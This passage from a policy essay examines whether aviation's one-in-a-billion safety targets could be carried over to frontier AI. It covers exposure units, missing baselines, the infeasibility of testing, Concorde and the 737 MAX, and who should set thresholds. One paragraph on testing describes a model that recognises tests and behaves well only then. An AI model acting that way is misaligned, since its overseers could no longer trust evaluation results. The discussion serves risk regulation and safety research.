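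Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, make the most literal use of 10⁻⁹. In their scheme, a public authority first fixes an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions in which it applies. A developer then tests the system statistically, without needing access to its internal workings. Their worked example is a car's emergency braking system, with δ set at 10⁻⁹ per operating hour and divided among three causes of failure: glare, a damaged lens and sensor noise. The risk budget is:

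w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ ≤ δ

Here P is the chance of failure under each condition, and w weights that condition by how often the car meets it. In aviation, 10⁻⁹ is already the share of a larger total allotted to one failure condition. Levy and Perl treat it as the total and divide it again, so their example is considerably stricter than the rule it comes from.

Aviation is also a poor precedent for setting numeric limits for software. Levy and Perl argue that aviation's methods prove such limits are possible for highly complex systems, but under the European guidance on the certification limit, those methods generally do not apply directly to software.

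Testing to that level would be extremely demanding. Levy and Perl calculate the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula for how far an average from a sample may lie from the true value. For a margin of error of 10⁻⁹ and 99 percent confidence, it gives:

ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

A computer checking a million images a second would need more than 70,000 years to finish the test. A more efficient formula would greatly reduce the number of images, but even a simple pass-or-fail test would require about 4.6 billion trials in a row without a failure. The test also measures failures per image, while the limit is per hour, so someone would have to decide how many separate chances to fail there are in an hour.

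Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and leave certification of a real one to later work. Their method covers a system's own errors and excludes deliberate attacks, so it would not apply to a terrorist getting help from a language model, which is one of the main dangers Koessler and colleagues have in mind.

The forum post *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists the certification limit for aircraft alongside limits for buildings, dams, rockets and reactors. It argues that people who gamble with everyone's lives should accept far less risk than engineers do when they design a skyscraper that might collapse. The post gives the limits as base-10 logarithms of the odds, so one in a billion becomes −9.

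The list shows how cautious other fields are, but its figures can't be ranked directly because their exposure units differ. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, aviation's 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes to 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year for each failure condition. That is 30 times looser than the European figure of 10⁻⁷ per year for buildings such as concert halls, although the unconverted figures make aviation look a hundred times stricter. The writer does not want regulators to ask AI companies for a similar number, expecting "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments", and instead favours abundant caution and reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

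### What companies and regulators state now

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. The commitment let them define the thresholds by model capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or other factors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that acceptance criteria for frontier AI are most often capability thresholds. It contrasts these with aviation's 10⁻⁹ certification limit, which it takes from Koessler and colleagues.

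Some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, connect their capability thresholds to general scenarios of harm. The scenarios clarify what the companies want to prevent, but Ziosi and colleagues object that they mainly show that a harm is possible and often leave out external factors that affect how likely it is. Meta also assesses benefits alongside risks, and Anthropic weighs risks against benefits when it defines its standards for releasing models.

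Many developers also assess marginal risk, the increase in risk that an AI system causes over a stated baseline, but they do not share a common baseline. Some compare a new model with human performance or an earlier state of the world, and others compare it with their own previous model or with competitors' models. The British Air Registration Board, by contrast, used a measured accident rate as its baseline for automatic landing.

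If each new model's risk is compared only with the previous model's, small increases can add up unnoticed. Ten successive increases of 10 percent would leave the risk about 2.6 times as high as at the start. Koessler and colleagues add that a percentage increase means little unless the original risk is known, since 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more from shark attacks.

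Touzet and colleagues note that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to model systemic risks. The EU's AI Act requires measures against such risks to be proportionate to their severity and probability. The Act's one prominent number, 10²⁵ computing operations, is the amount of training above which a model is presumed to need closer oversight, not a limit on acceptable harm. Levy and Perl found no measurable definition of acceptable risk in the Act, in the voluntary American framework for managing AI risk or in China's rules. A developer that estimates the chance of a catastrophe, as European rules encourage, therefore has no official figure to compare the estimate with.

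## Can an aviation-style target be set for frontier AI?

A regulator could not simply adopt 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour as the official figure for AI, because the harm this rate permits depends on which hours the regulator counts and how many people die in each accident.

### Units and severity

These three illustrations use invented inputs:

| How the regulator reads the target | Calculation | Permitted risk |
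|---|---|---|
| Per hour of use, with a billion people each using AI for an hour a day | 10⁹ × 365 × 5 × 10⁻⁹ | About 1,800 events a year |
| Per hour of operation, with one system running all year | 8,760 × 5 × 10⁻⁹ | About 1 chance in 23,000 a year |
| Same expected deaths per hour of operation as in aviation, with 150 deaths in an air accident and 8 billion in an AI catastrophe | 8,760 × 5 × 10⁻⁹ × 150 ÷ (8 × 10⁹) | About 8 × 10⁻¹³ a year |

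A regulator might consider allowing 1,800 events a year if each were a single death caused by bad medical advice, but not if each were an attack on a city. At the other extreme, a target of 8 × 10⁻¹³ is less than one chance in a trillion, and nobody could distinguish a system that meets it from one a thousand times more dangerous.

That figure also depends on matching AI to aviation hour for hour. In 2025 aircraft flew about 15 million hours in the Asian and Pacific areas that ICAO's regional monitors cover, so the vertical target allowed about 11 expected deaths there. If AI were allowed the same yearly total, the permitted chance would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, about 1,700 times higher than the hour-for-hour figure. The Dutch nuclear rule cuts the permitted chance a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in deaths. Applying it to the single system would give about 10⁻²⁰, which has no practical meaning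 because a rule made for industrial accidents is being extended to the whole world's population.

The mismatch does not rule out a target, because engineers already choose units to suit the hazard. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of a reactor's emergency shutdown system, for which the useful measure is the chance of failure each time it is called on. Flight controls are most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may suit them better than a rate per hour.

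An AI safeguard that matters only when someone asks for help with a weapon resembles the shutdown system, so a regulator could count failures per dangerous request. A limit on catastrophes makes more sense per release or per year than per hour. Koessler and colleagues think the risks could come largely from a few decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model.

The regulator would still have to say which harms count. American nuclear regulators consider harm to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles, but an AI company sells its services worldwide and the harm could happen anywhere. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit might count harm by malicious users but not harm to workers whom AI displaces.

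Several targets would probably work better than one. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, the experts favored separate risk thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22), and opposed a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67).

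### The missing baseline

Aviation planners set targets by starting from the existing accident rate and aiming for a lower one. Davies and Sharpe, whom Brooker quotes in his work on safety targets, remarked that if there had been no collisions, nobody could derive a sensible target. Frontier AI has the same problem for the harms that worry people most, because there is no record of catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

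At the AI Action Summit, people from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed this problem with AI developers and officials. OECD.AI's account has the heading "Beware the analogy". Participants pointed out that frontier systems are new, constantly changing and usable for almost anything, and that there is little data on past incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

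The nuclear example shows that regulators can set a numerical safety target without a long operating history, but they may never be able to check whether it is met. Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that reactors are too few and too varied in design for anyone ever to test engineers' reliability predictions against service records.

Near misses could supply some of the missing data, as they can in aviation. Brooker (2007), in *Are There Good Air Traffic Management Safety Indicators For Very Safe Systems?*, considered counting incidents where controllers had used up all their defences. The AI equivalent would be a case where a model or its user got past every safeguard but, for some other reason, caused no harm.

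Estimating a catastrophe rate from a count of near misses requires knowing what share of them end in catastrophe. For aircraft at the same level, geometry helps estimate that share. Japan's monitors put the probability that two such aircraft overlap in height at 0.54. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate how often a person who gets weapon instructions from a model goes on to build and use the weapon. Brooker also asked how anyone could test a claim to know the underlying accident rate, and such a claim would be even harder to test for AI.

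If a harm already occurs without AI, a regulator can set a target for marginal risk, the risk that AI adds, without a history of AI accidents. It could limit the number of extra cyberattacks, for instance, because there are records of attacks carried out without AI. This doesn't work for a system escaping human control, because there is no earlier rate from which to measure an increase.

Koessler and colleagues warn that, even for cyberattacks, including competitors' expected models in the baseline would let each company behave recklessly because it expected the others to do so. A baseline from a fixed year would avoid this, but over time it would become harder to separate the effect of AI from other changes.

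### Showing that a system meets the target

Suppose a regulator chose 5 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour anyway. To be 95 percent confident that a system met the limit, testers would need this many hours without a failure:

ln(20) ÷ (5 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 600 million

One copy of the system would need about 68,000 years. (This is half the figure for aircraft collisions, which count as two accidents each.)

Software engineers have known about this obstacle for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies being tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. They also asked whether testers could fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. Using data from six experimental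 programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for some time without failing should expect an even chance that it will run that long again. Having that much confidence in the next billion hours therefore requires about a billion hours of operation without failure.

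A good record with earlier products is only limited evidence that the next one will succeed. After n successes in n attempts, the same kind of reasoning puts the chance of another success at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). By this estimate, a developer whose ten previous models had all met the target would still have a 1 in 12 chance of missing it with the next.

AI developers have an advantage over the makers of flight computers because copies of an AI model are much cheaper. Butler and Finelli noted that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive system. A hundred thousand copies of an AI model would accumulate 600 million hours of operation in 250 days, and a billion people using a model for an hour a day would reach that total in under 15 hours.

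Butler and Finelli also found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, a system with one real input a month would need only 16 days of testing. The exception might cover a safeguard against rare requests about weapons, if someone can judge just as quickly whether each answer was dangerous.

Any such calculation requires tests that resemble real use, and designing them is the harder problem. Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier AI are still immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

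Attackers search for weaknesses rather than choosing inputs at random, and they can share what they find. A prompt that random testing would hit once in a billion tries could cause failures every day after somebody published it.

The evidence can also mislead if a model recognises tests and behaves well whenever it does, because the hours spent on those tests provide no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. A model that noticed 90 percent of its tests would need 6 billion hours of testing instead of 600 million, and if it noticed every test, more testing would not help. Testers may not know what percentage a model notices.

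Engineers often combine several protections to avoid endless testing. Three independent safeguards that each fail once in a thousand attacks would fail together once in a billion. But Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If half the attacks that beat one AI safeguard also beat the next, all three would fail together about once in 4,000 attacks.

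A less ambitious target would be easier to test. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He also argued that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. For an AI safeguard, 30,000 passes in a row would show with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 attempts of the kind tested. That would be useful, although the demonstrated limit would still be far higher than 5 × 10⁻⁹.

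### How airliners became reliable

Airliners seem to be a counterexample, since manufacturers predict extreme reliability before a new type enters service and are usually right. Downer argues that these predictions really rest on decades of experience with similar aircraft. Manufacturers change designs slowly, investigate failures thoroughly and keep what they learn. Although electronic flight controls and composite materials both promised to save fuel, manufacturers put them in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades.

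Downer's main exception is Concorde, whose design differed radically from earlier airliners. Fourteen entered service and made about 50,000 flights, with one fatal crash, in 2000. He considers it roughly ten times less reliable than conventional airliners, although one crash gives only a rough estimate of the crash rate. Engineers had derived the FAA's certification probabilities for Concorde, but these strict numerical targets did not make up for the lack of service experience.

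Frontier AI looks more like Concorde in this respect. Developers replace models quickly, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are, so one model's good safety record is uncertain evidence about its successor. Developers could still adopt some of aviation's practices by sharing the results of incident investigations, keeping safeguards stable across several models and releasing new models gradually. They would have to accept slower progress, as aircraft manufacturers did.

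### The incentive to underestimate

A limit gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate, and Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit uncertain evidence to get the result they want. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues shared this concern, giving an average score of 1.44 to the statement that companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how commercial pressure can affect a safety assessment. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an automatic system called MCAS pushed their noses down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. An international panel examined how the FAA had approved the flight controls. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* reports that the panel found Boeing had withheld key information from regulators and pilots. Some Boeing employees had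 authority to approve design changes on the FAA's behalf, and Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the panel found evidence of "undue pressures" on them. The panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists, who knew too little about MCAS.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes how MCAS changed during development from a "relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". The panel asked whether poor communication had helped the consequences of that change go unnoticed. It also criticised the rules for approving modified aircraft because they worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects. Comparing each AI model only with the one before can miss cumulative effects in the same way.

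These findings support the worry about companies that help judge their own products. They are weaker evidence that a numeric limit causes low estimates, since pressure and withheld information can also undermine an approval that involves no number. A company can also bias judgments other than the probability estimate. In aircraft certification, for example, a failure rated less than catastrophic is subject to a looser probability limit.

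Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates, or require more assessors with more varied backgrounds, including people from outside the company. A company could also divide a biological attack into steps, from the initial idea to the release of the weapon, and have a different person estimate the model's contribution to each one. This makes it harder for any one assessor to push the overall estimate below a known limit, but multiplying the estimates compounds any bias the assessors share. For example, if five probabilities are each 20 percent too low, their product is 67 percent too low.

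To carry out checks, a regulator needs enough expert staff, which the FAA lacked for the 737 MAX. It also needs information that no single organisation has. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence about potential attackers. The surveyed experts preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) for verifying whether a system exceeds a threshold.

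### Who sets the number

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limit. Whoever sets it must decide how much to value a human life or the interests of future generations, and companies now make such decisions implicitly whenever they release a model.

The surveyed experts favoured a broader group. Between 126 and 128 of them answered each of these questions:

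| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| A panel including governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Part of the reason may be concern about conflicts of interest. The statement that such conflicts can influence how thresholds are set scored 1.54, the second-highest of 98 statements. The experts gave only moderate support (0.61) to basing AI risk thresholds on those of other industries, and somewhat more (0.82) to the concern that those thresholds may not apply to AI. The participants came from the OECD's network of AI experts and from invited researchers, so the results do not represent public opinion. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that the questions may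 have implied that thresholds are desirable.

They valued input from the general public (0.66) less than input from researchers (1.43) or AI companies (1.12), and some doubted that the public has enough technical knowledge. That doubt is a good reason to leave the risk estimate to specialists, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk other people should bear. Participants at the AI Action Summit also warned that a numeric threshold can hide the value judgments behind it.

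A regulator could consult a panel and still make the final decision, which would satisfy much of what both Koessler and colleagues and the surveyed experts want. The harder problem is that frontier AI has no counterpart to ICAO, so a national regulator that set a limit on the risk of global catastrophe would also be setting it for people in other countries, who would have no say.
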